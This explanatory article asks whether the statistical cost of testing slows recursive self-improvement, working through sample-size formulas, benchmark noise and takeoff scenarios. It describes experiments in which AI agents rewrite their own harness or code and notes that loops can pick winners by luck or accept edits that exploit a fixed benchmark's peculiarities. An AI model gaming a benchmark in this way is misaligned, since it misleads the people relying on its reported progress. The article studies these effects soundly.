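# Statistical power and the cost of evaluation as a brake on recursive self-improvement

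## Why might testing limit how fast an AI can improve itself?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems carry out or speed up the next round. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. According to a July 2026 note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models, while others use it only for feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the broad sense, which includes cases where people still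 do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

Much of the interest in recursive self-improvement concerns takeoff speed, or how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The fastest scenarios usually involve a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms accelerate AI progress while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says that experts "disagree wildly" about whether one could happen. Some foresee several years of progress compressed into one, while others expect an obstacle to break the feedback loop. One possible obstacle is that a system that changes itself has to test whether the change helped, which takes resources.

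### A self-improvement loop at work

A self-improvement loop proposes a change to a system, tests it, and keeps or rejects it. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small loop in which a language model edits its own harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model itself stays the same. They scored the edits on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way. Their benchmark had 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench-2.0, in which an agent works at a computer's command line and a program checks what it produces.

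Each round begins with the agent attempting the tasks under its current harness. Software groups the failures by cause. The same model, under the same harness, then reads the groups and writes several small edits to the harness, each aimed at one kind of failure. One edit for a model called MiniMax M2.5 added an instruction to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible. Another interrupted the agent after 50 tool messages with an instruction to stop repeating itself and take the smallest remaining step. The agent then attempts all 64 tasks twice under each edited harness. A complete attempt at one task is called a rollout, so testing each edit takes 128 rollouts.

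The current version is the incumbent, the changed version tested against it is the candidate, and an acceptance rule uses the test results to decide whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The rule in this experiment uses two groups of tasks, 43 whose failures the model can examine and 21 that are hidden from it (the published percentages imply these numbers). A candidate is accepted if it passes more attempts in one group and no fewer in the other. The accepted edits go into the next harness, which shapes how the model writes the next batch of edits, so the loop is modestly recursive. MiniMax M2.5 went from passing 42.2% of attempts to 53.9%.

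A single extra pass can satisfy that rule. An edit that did nothing would have about an even chance of matching or beating the incumbent in each group by luck, so it would meet the rule in both groups somewhat more than a quarter of the time. Luck can't explain the largest gain in the experiment, 40.6 percentage points for the model GLM-5 on a different benchmark, but it could explain the smallest gains. On unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, GLM-5's score rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, or one more pass in 66 attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that scores from a single run on that benchmark differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is chosen.

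*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will serve its goals better than leaving the code alone, so it must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Systems built around learned models usually have to rely on test results because such proofs are rarely available. Whether an extra tool helps a coding agent, for instance, depends on the model's training and on the task.

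*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Its system rewrites the code of a coding agent and keeps an archive of earlier versions to branch from. In the SWE-bench experiment, each new version first tries 10 tasks. Those that can still edit code go on to 50 more, and only the strongest reach 200, because full tests are expensive and the scores are noisy. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calls this general pattern "evaluate-and-select" and notes that testing *M* candidates on *N* tasks takes *M* × *N* rollouts.

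### The argument, step by step

The effect size is the true difference in performance between the candidate and the incumbent, usually given in percentage points. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size.

1. As a system improves, the gains that remain get smaller.
2. The number of samples needed to detect a gain grows as the inverse square of its size.
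3. Each sample costs more as the tasks get longer.
4. The resources for testing are limited.
5. So the loop slows.

The inverse-square relation between the size of a gain and the number of samples needed to detect it is mathematical. If the gain is half as large, a test of the same power needs four times as many independent samples, other things equal. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) derive a sufficient sample size of this form for a loop that accepts a change only with a statistical certificate. They add that controlling the risk of false acceptances "does not ensure affordable evidence". The other claims, that gains shrink, samples become more expensive and resources are limited, are empirical, and any of them could turn out to be false or too weak to matter.

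The argument assumes that gains shrink, with progress coming increasingly from many small refinements. A general slowdown in ideas doesn't establish this. Economists who model research speak of a fishing-out effect, in which later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones, and Forethought describes how recent models of self-improvement inherit it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar term for progress that gets harder as capability nears the research frontier. But ideas that are harder to find aren't necessarily smaller. A field might advance through a few rare, large discoveries, which need little testing to confirm.

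The claim about longer tasks rests on how AI capability has grown. An agent's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time each task takes and finds where the curve crosses 50%. As horizons grow, benchmarks need longer tasks, because a benchmark can't distinguish between two versions that both pass everything. Longer tasks generally mean longer rollouts, but the cost need not rise in proportion, because a time horizon measures the human labour an agent can replace, and agents usually finish the tasks they can solve much faster than people do.

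In a software intelligence explosion, hardware is fixed by definition, so the compute available for testing is limited. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates software progress from two inputs, the cognitive labour of designing algorithms and the compute for experiments that test them. It holds the experimental compute constant while the labour grows. However, the same chips can run more tests if better software makes each rollout use less compute.

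Whether testing slows self-improvement therefore depends on how fast the funds available for testing grow relative to the cost of verifying progress. Suppose that over some period the typical gain halves and the cost of a rollout doubles. Detecting each change then takes four times as many samples at twice the cost per sample, so it costs eight times as much. It also takes two such changes to make the progress that one used to make, so verifying the same amount of progress costs sixteen times as much. A loop would keep its pace if the funds available for testing also grew sixteenfold. With less growth it would slow, unless testing had been such a small share of its spending that the increase made little difference.

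The list omits another assumption, that the loop has to detect each gain before keeping it. Ren and colleagues built a loop that doesn't. Their agent writes several modifications of its own code, inspects them, and combines those that look compatible. The loop checks only that the resulting program is valid and runs. Without testing candidates on tasks along the way, the agent raised its score on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 86.7%. Those were large gains from a simple starting point, and it's less clear that inspection alone would work when the remaining improvements are slight and their effects hard to foresee. Still, the result means the argument applies to loops that test, not to self-improvement in general.

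### Where the argument comes from

No single source seems to state the whole argument, so this section assembles it from ordinary statistics, the literature on evaluating language models, and models of takeoff. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sums up the sceptical position in three claims: self-training degrades without an outside signal, compute and physical constraints may prevent runaway growth, and current systems lack research taste, the ability to pick promising problems. These claims do not include the cost of telling a good change from a useless one.

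Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider a related objection, that improving algorithms often requires experiments that need a lot of compute, and find possible workarounds. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats whether important algorithmic advances need a lot of compute to demonstrate as a key question. Josephson's question concerns the scale at which an improvement shows up, whereas the inverse-square argument would apply even to improvements visible in small models. METR lists experiments among the bottlenecks that might make an acceleration fizzle out, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

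The closest ancestor is probably a 2020 forecast of how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the training computation as a product:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *KP*<sup>α</sup>

Here *F* is the computation the model uses per second of its experience, *H* is the "effective horizon length" in seconds, and *KP*<sup>α</sup> is the number of horizons of data that a model with *P* parameters needs, with *K* and α as scaling constants. The effective horizon is roughly how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model made it better. The formula applies to training rather than to deciding whether to accept a finished change, but both calculations multiply the number of samples by the length of each. Cotra considered every value of *H* from one second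 to several years plausible and called *H* the biggest source of uncertainty in the estimate.

Later work provides evidence for the relation in simple settings but also reasons to doubt its use in forecasting. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) found that the number of samples needed to reach a given performance grows linearly with the horizon, from a fixed minimum. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, points out that a model can do most of its learning on short tasks, so multiplying by the full length of the final task overestimates the training needed. A self-improvement loop might similarly reduce its testing by using mostly short tasks, if gains on those tasks predict gains on long ones.

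### Compute, time and tasks

Discussions of costly evaluation often run together money or compute, elapsed time, and the supply of good tasks. They respond to different remedies.

Of the resources that testing uses, compute is the easiest to measure, and it rises with both the number of rollouts and their length. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that, in three self-improvement methods, checking candidates and incumbents used between 74.8% and 93.6% of all the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) that went into improving the agent. Cheaper chips and more efficient models reduce the cost of this compute, and a rich enough developer can pay for it.

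A test for a small gain needs more rollouts than a test for a large one, but with enough machines the rollouts can all run at once and the test can finish just as soon. Longer tasks do add delay, which more machines can't remove. Rounds of self-improvement also can't fully overlap if each one starts from the version accepted in the last. Forethought calls the time to go once around the feedback loop its generation time, and shows that growth cannot approach a vertical asymptote, where capability becomes infinite at a finite date, unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If every round had to include a one-day test, the generation time could never fall below a day, which would rule out the asymptote found in some takeoff models. Capability could still grow very fast, even faster than exponentially.

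Good tasks are scarce mainly because of the human work they require, not a shortage of chips. Somebody has to write each one, make sure the marking is fair and, to measure a time horizon, pay skilled people to do it against the clock. In a January 2026 note published by METR (2026), a main author of the original time-horizon study calls building the tasks and timing people on them "both super expensive". The study had only about 170 tasks, and too few longer than two hours to evaluate upcoming models. Measuring the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty.

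METR enlarged its task collection, but its *February 2026 progress report* already described the larger version as nearly saturated. The collection then had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 essay. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Running the model more times on those 19 tasks would measure its performance on them more precisely, but would provide very little information about how it would do on long tasks that nobody has written yet.

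## How many samples does it take to detect an improvement?

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its makers could have written, so a system that passes 50% of them might pass 47% or 53% of another set of the same kind. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied the standard treatment of such errors to language models, treating the tasks as random draws from a large unseen population and estimating how far the sample average is likely to be from the population average. It follows that the number of samples needed to detect a gain is inversely proportional to the square of the gain's size.

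### From a standard error to a sample size

A system scores 1 for each task it passes and 0 for each it fails. If it would pass a share *p* of the whole population of tasks, a single score has a variance of σ² = *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%. Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result, σ/√*n*, is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. With 100 tasks and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many tasks, because it shrinks with the square root of *n*.

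A comparison contains two such errors. If the incumbent and the candidate each attempt their own *n* tasks, and their scores have about the same variance σ², the variances add and the measured difference has a standard error of √(2σ²/*n*).

The test also needs a threshold above which a measured difference counts as real. The false-positive rate, α, is the chance that the measured scores of two equally good systems differ by more than this threshold. Researchers usually set α at 5% and use a two-sided test, which leaves a 2.5% chance that an equally good candidate looks better by luck and a 2.5% chance that it looks worse. Errors in an average of many scores follow a bell curve, and only 2.5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard errors above its centre, so the threshold is *z*<sub>α/2</sub> = 1.96 standard errors.

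Now suppose the candidate really is better, by an effect size of δ. The measured differences then scatter around δ instead of around zero. If δ were exactly at the threshold, half of them would fall short and the test would have a power of only 50%. For a power of 80%, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. That distance is *z*<sub>β</sub>, where β is the chance of missing the gain, here 20%. Putting the two distances together:

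δ = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>) × √(2σ²/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives the number of tasks that each system has to attempt:

*n* = 2(*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)²σ² / δ²

With these settings, (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² is about 7.85. At 50% accuracy, detecting a gain of 5 points (δ = 0.05) takes about 1,570 tasks per system, detecting a gain of 2 points about 9,800, and detecting a gain of 1 point about 39,000.

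The other settings affect the sample size much less than δ does. A self-improvement loop only needs to test whether the candidate is better, so it could use a one-sided test at the 5% level, which would require about a fifth fewer tasks. At 90% accuracy the variance is lower, so detecting a 1-point gain takes about 14,000 tasks per system.

The derivation uses the bell curve as an approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of items but gives error bars that are too narrow below a few hundred. The sample sizes above are large enough for it, but many agent benchmarks are too small.

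### Testing both versions on the same tasks

Much of the noise in the comparison above comes from one system drawing easier tasks than the other. A paired test removes that source of error by giving both systems the same tasks and analysing the difference on each one. The difference is +1 if only the candidate passes, −1 if only the incumbent passes, and 0 otherwise.

An appendix to Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works out the variance of these differences, σ<sub>d</sub>². It equals the share of tasks on which the two systems disagree, minus δ², which is negligible for small gains. There is now one average with one error instead of two, so the 2 drops out of the formula:

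*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)²σ<sub>d</sub>² / δ²

If the two systems disagree on 10% of tasks, detecting a 1-point gain takes about 7,800 tasks. Both systems attempt every task, so the paired test needs about 15,700 rollouts, compared with 78,500 for the unpaired test.

In practice, the saving from pairing depends on how much the two systems have in common. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents program inside a game engine, has 84 core tasks. For a typical pair of models, 84 tasks are enough to detect a gap of 9.2 points with pairing and 18.3 points without it. Since the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, an unpaired comparison would need about four times as many tasks to detect the same gap.

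A disagreement rate of 10% is plausible for a loop that makes modest edits. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and found paired variances between about 0.03 and 0.2, which correspond to disagreement on roughly 3% to 20% of items. Comparisons between different models are usually noisier. Wang's rule of thumb for a single attempt per task implies disagreement on about 25% of tasks at 50% accuracy, and detecting a 1-point gain would then take about 19,600 tasks.

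The inverse-square relation fails in the best case, where the candidate passes every task the incumbent passes and a few more. Every disagreement is then a win for the candidate, so the disagreement rate equals the gain, δ. Substituting δ for σ<sub>d</sub>² makes *n* proportional to 1/δ, so detecting a gain half as large takes only twice as many tasks.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates this case exactly for tests of language-model agents. With no losses, an agent needs at least six wins to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level. If two agents were equally good, five disagreements would all favor the same agent 6.25% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold, but six would do so only 3.1% of the time. To have an 80% chance of at least six wins, a test needs enough tasks to produce about eight on average, which is about 800 tasks for a 1-point gain.

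| True gain | Separate tasks for each system, 50% accuracy | Same tasks, 10% disagreement | Same tasks, candidate never loses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 per system | 310 | 157 |
| 2 points | 9,800 per system | 1,950 | 400 |
| 1 point | 39,000 per system | 7,800 | 800 |

Small benchmarks cannot reliably detect small improvements, even in the best case. The experiments in *Consistency Is Not Correction* used 60 tasks per benchmark, which gave a 7.9% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) shows that, because of the six-win requirement, a test on *n* tasks can never confirm a measured gap smaller than 6/*n*, or 12.5 points for a set of 48 SWE-bench tasks. Real agents also fail some tasks that their rivals pass, and in simulations based on the observed disagreements, 80% power required a gap of 20.7 points.

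A self-improvement loop is unlikely to stay in the best case for long, because even two copies of the same agent will disagree on some tasks. As edits get smaller, the disagreement rate falls only until it reaches the level that chance alone produces. From there, the number of samples needed again grows with the inverse square of the improvement.

### New tasks and repeated runs

Every score contains both task-sampling noise, which depends on the tasks the benchmark happens to hold, and run-to-run noise, which depends on what the agent happens to do when it attempts them. If *x* is the system's chance of passing a given task, the variance of a single score divides exactly into the two:

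σ² = Var(*x*) + average of *x*(1 − *x*)

Var(*x*) is the task-sampling part and is large when some tasks are much harder than others. The average of *x*(1 − *x*) is the run-to-run part and is large when many tasks have a near-even chance of being passed. In Miller's example, the chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so task-sampling noise contributes 1/12 and run-to-run noise contributes 1/6, for a total variance of 1/4.

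Attempting each task *K* times and averaging the results divides the run-to-run part of the variance by *K* but doesn't change the task-sampling part. In Miller's example, two attempts per task cut the total variance by a third and four attempts cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Wang illustrates the limit with two systems that always repeat their answers. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. Rerunning the test would never change these scores, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

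Miller's general formula for a paired test keeps the two kinds of noise separate:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)²(ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K* + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*) / δ²

Here ω² measures how much the true difference between the systems varies from task to task, and σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the systems' run-to-run variances. For a benchmark of 198 questions with invented but reasonable variances, Miller calculates that going from one attempt per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited attempts would reduce the smallest detectable gain only to about 6.6 points, while using the same number of rollouts as the ten attempts on ten times as many questions, with one attempt each, would reduce it to about 4.2. When new tasks are available, running them is always a better use of rollouts than repeating old ones,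 because it reduces the noise from task-to-task variation as well as the run-to-run noise.

Repeating tasks helps more when the candidate is a light edit of the incumbent. If an edit raised the chance of passing by exactly 1 point on every task, ω² would be zero, and a loop could confirm the gain by running a few tasks many times. Wang describes a comparison close to this case, between two training runs that started from the same version of a model. On SWE-bench Verified, the task-sampling part of the standard error was about a sixth of the run-to-run part. Averaging 36 attempts per task would have made it possible to detect effects about a quarter as large as those detectable with one attempt. For small edits, a shortage of tasks may therefore be less of an obstacle than it first appears, although the number of rollouts needed still grows with the inverse square of the gain.

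If only the tasks in the benchmark matter, the only relevant noise is the variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates the sample size for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, treating each complete run as one sample. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, or 18,000 rollouts per agent. The result would apply only to those 500 tasks, so an edit that exploited their peculiarities would pass the test as easily as one that made the agent better at software repair.

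### Related tasks

All these formulas assume that tasks are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or several repairs to one piece of software. An agent that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so additional questions about the same passage add less information than questions about new passages would.

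Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. It starts from the ordinary variance of the average and adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same group:

SE<sub>clustered</sub>² = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>j</sub> − *s̄*)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks *i* and *j* that share a group, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the score on task *i*, and *s̄* is the average score. If a model tends to pass or fail related tasks together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows, but the products cancel out if the results are unrelated. If every group has *m* tasks and any two scores within a group have correlation ρ, the required number of tasks is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

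The adjustment can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 under the ordinary formula. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 items were equivalent to roughly 700 independent ones.

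In a paired test, the differences between the systems may cluster. An edit that tells a coding agent how to run one project's tests might help with every task from that project and with nothing else. The 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* share 11 game worlds, so the paper also calculates confidence intervals that treat the worlds, not the tasks, as independent. Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster. The 128 rollouts per edit in the *Self-Harness* loop covered only 64 tasks, so a test that treated the rollouts as independent would overstate its precision.

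### Dividing a gain into small steps

Suppose a total gain of *G* comes in *k* equal steps and the loop confirms each step at the same power before starting the next. Each step is worth *G*/*k*, so each test needs a number of samples proportional to *k*²/*G*². There are *k* tests, and the total is proportional to

*k* × *k*²/*G*² = *k*³/*G*²

Suppose accuracy is around 50% and improves by 10 points, with separate tasks for each system. If the gain comes in two steps of 5 points, confirming it takes two tests of 1,570 tasks per system, or 3,140 per system in total. If it comes in ten steps of 1 point, confirming it takes ten tests of 39,000 tasks per system, or about 390,000 in total. The ten small steps require 125 times as many tasks as the two large ones for the same final improvement.

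The total number of samples grows with *k*³, where *k* is the number of steps, only if the variance stays the same as the steps shrink. Pairing reduces the samples needed for both routes, but the ten steps still need about 125 times as many as the two if the disagreement rate doesn't change. If smaller edits also change fewer results, the ratio is lower. In the best case, where the candidate never fails a task that the current version passes, the total grows with *k*² and the ratio is 25. In a real loop, run-to-run noise moves the growth back towards *k*³.

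Failed candidates increase the total number of samples needed, but they don't necessarily change the ratio between the samples needed for small improvements and for large ones. At 80% power, a loop misses a fifth of the real improvements it tests, so it needs 1.25 good candidates for every one it keeps, whatever the size of the improvement. Useless candidates take as many samples to test as good ones, and would change the ratio only if small improvements were easier or harder to find than large ones.

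Confirming each small step separately takes many more tasks than testing them together. A single test of the starting version against the final one would only have to detect a 10-point improvement, which takes about 390 tasks per system, but it couldn't show which of the ten steps had helped.

### Weak tests and exaggerated winners

A developer who can't afford these samples may run a smaller test anyway. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) proposes reporting a benchmark's task count as a fraction of the number needed to detect the claimed difference. For a 1-point gain with 10% disagreement, that fraction is about 0.06 on a 500-task benchmark.

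Underpowered comparisons were common in language research well before self-improving agents. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined GLUE, then a popular collection of language-understanding tests. One of its test sets, MRPC, had 1,725 examples, and a new system needed to lead the best existing one by about 1.6 points for 80% power. Published improvements on MRPC averaged 0.6 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the GLUE comparisons they collected had adequate power.

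Tests with low statistical power miss real improvements and exaggerate the ones they detect. Card and colleagues consider a 500-item benchmark on which a new model has a true gain of 2 points and disagrees with the old model on 10% of items. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so a measured gain must reach about 2.8 points to be statistically significant. With a true gain of 2 points, that happens only when sampling error inflates the measurement enough. This occurs about a quarter of the time, and the measured gain is then on average 1.9 times the true gain. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

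Low power also raises the share of accepted changes that are worthless. If 10 of 100 candidate changes are real improvements and the other 90 make no difference, a two-sided 5% test will accept about 2 of the 90 by chance. At 80% power it also accepts about 8 of the real improvements, so roughly a fifth of the accepted changes are worthless. At 25% power it accepts only 2 or 3 of the real improvements, so nearly half of the accepted changes are worthless.

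In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) compares two configurations of an agent on five coding tasks. In a single run, one configuration beat the other by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, helped by a lead of 0.300 on one task. When Jarmak then ran each configuration three times, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task disappeared.

Picking the best of several candidates exaggerates even without a significance threshold. Hu and Tang work out by how much. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and *e* the standard deviation of the noise in their scores. The best-scoring of *K* candidates will on average beat the group's mean score by

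κ<sub>K</sub> × √(*s*² + *e*²)

where κ<sub>K</sub> is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Only a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of that lead is real. If the true differences and the noise are both around 3 points, half of the lead is real. If the true differences shrink to 1 point while the noise stays at 3, only a tenth is. A loop that keeps using the same benchmark as its gains shrink will therefore choose its winners more and more by luck.

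In Hu and Tang's experiments, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions in each round, and the loop scored them on the same small set of items every time. Hu and Tang also scored the loop's final choice on 600 items that the loop had never used. The loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high when the small set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

### Testing many candidates

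A false-positive rate applies to a single test, but a self-improvement loop may run hundreds. If twenty useless candidates each have a 2.5% chance of passing as improvements, and their errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of candidates.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applies a related correction to all 36 pairwise comparisons in a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, would have passed an ordinary 5% test but were not significant after the correction. The analysis was unpaired because only the overall scores were public, and a paired one might have confirmed more of the gaps.

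Each test needs more samples as the threshold gets stricter, but the number grows slowly. For twenty candidates, *z*<sub>α/2</sub> goes from 1.96 to 3.02, and each test needs 1.9 times as many samples to keep its power at 80%. For a thousand candidates, each test needs about 3.1 times as many. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* similarly reports that detecting a 1-point improvement takes 77 runs instead of 36 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would suit fifty candidates. By contrast, detecting a gain one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many samples.

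The correction doesn't cover a loop that tests every generation on the same tasks. Hu and Tang point out that an ordinary significance level holds for one candidate, chosen in advance and tested on tasks that played no part in earlier decisions. They found that scoring the starting and current versions on 64 unused items removes the average bias from a loop's reported gain. A single such estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, so it could reveal a badly inflated total gain but not confirm a small improvement.

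## How noisy are language-model benchmarks?

The number of rollouts a loop needs depends on how much its scores vary when the system has not changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measures this variation in coding agents, using three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at temperature 0 a model should always choose the most likely one. Each of the twelve combinations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 rollouts.

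One of the models, Qwen3-32B, averaged 23.9% over ten runs in the R2E-Gym harness, but individual runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Across the twelve combinations, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so some of the difference in standard deviation between the combinations may be due to chance.

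Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the noise. The standard deviation was higher than at the usual temperature for four of the six pairs of model and harness, and the same for the other two. The change could also make an agent much worse, as when the model DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in the simpler harness.

The usual power formula turns these standard deviations into a number of complete runs per agent, here for 80% power and a two-sided 5% test:

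| True gain | Standard deviation of 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rollouts in the experiment averaged about 426,000 tokens. At that length, the 18,000 rollouts per agent needed to confirm a 1-point gain would use about 15 billion tokens across both agents.

The table covers only run-to-run noise, because every run used the same 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the 500 tasks are a random sample of software repairs, a single score at that level has a standard error of 2.1 points, so run-to-run noise makes up about half of the variance. Averaging unlimited runs would still leave an uncertainty of about 1.5 points in how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind.

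The run-to-run noise comes from tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In five attempts at each task, DeepSWE-preview passed 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% had mixed results.

### How small differences grow

A model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including its own output. Once two runs differ by one token, the probabilities of all later tokens change. The agent may then run a different command, see a different result and try a different repair. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Runs at temperature 0 still differ because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on how the server divides up the work and which requests it processes together. If two tokens are almost equally likely,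 a rounding error can change which one the model chooses.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* compares two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task, which was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both runs used temperature 0 and produced the same first 93 tokens. One then continued with a plan to search for the class, and the other with a plan to check Django's source code. The first searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and passed. The example doesn't prove that the first differing word decided the result, since the runs could have diverged again later.

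According to the paper, longer tasks should amplify this noise, but pass-or-fail scoring limits how much. The standard deviation of a score on 500 independent tasks can't exceed 2.2 points, the value when every task has a 50% chance of success. With 50 tasks, the limit is 7.1 points. Small benchmarks can therefore be much noisier than SWE-bench Verified, even when the tasks are short. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points for nine models, each run 20 times on mathematics benchmarks. One of those benchmarks has 30 problems, for which the limit is about 9 points, so the highest figures are probably ranges rather than standard deviations.

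### How much of the variation is chance?

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reasoning strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. It also compared twelve models using the same plain prompt, and it repeated each configuration 30 times. The six benchmarks ranged from arithmetic puzzles and programming to writing sonnets. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model beat its nearest competitor in 88%.

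The team then divided the variance in scores on individual items among its causes. About three-quarters came from the number of tokens each attempt used and from lasting differences, such as some items being harder or some systems being better at certain benchmarks. Shifts that raised or lowered a whole run accounted for only 0.6% to 1.2%. Run-to-run noise is still not negligible, because when a system passes an item in one run and fails it in the next, most of that change is counted in the unexplained remainder, which was about 25%.

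*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives a similar figure for short programming problems. For a typical model, lasting differences in difficulty between problems accounted for about 74% of the variance in results, and chance accounted for the rest. The 495 runs per model covered only 99 problems, and 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate, including those among the top three. More runs on the same problems would help little because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems.

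Potamitis and colleagues also tried to reduce the variation. Lower temperatures, clearer prompts and more reasoning did not help, but a better evaluator did. Some of the strategies have the model score its own partial solutions and continue from the best ones. When the researchers replaced those scores with exact ones on one arithmetic puzzle, the results improved and varied less.

Run-to-run noise can also be very small. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. The model ran at temperature 0 and answered in a single turn, so small differences between runs had less chance to compound.

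### Agents that improve training code

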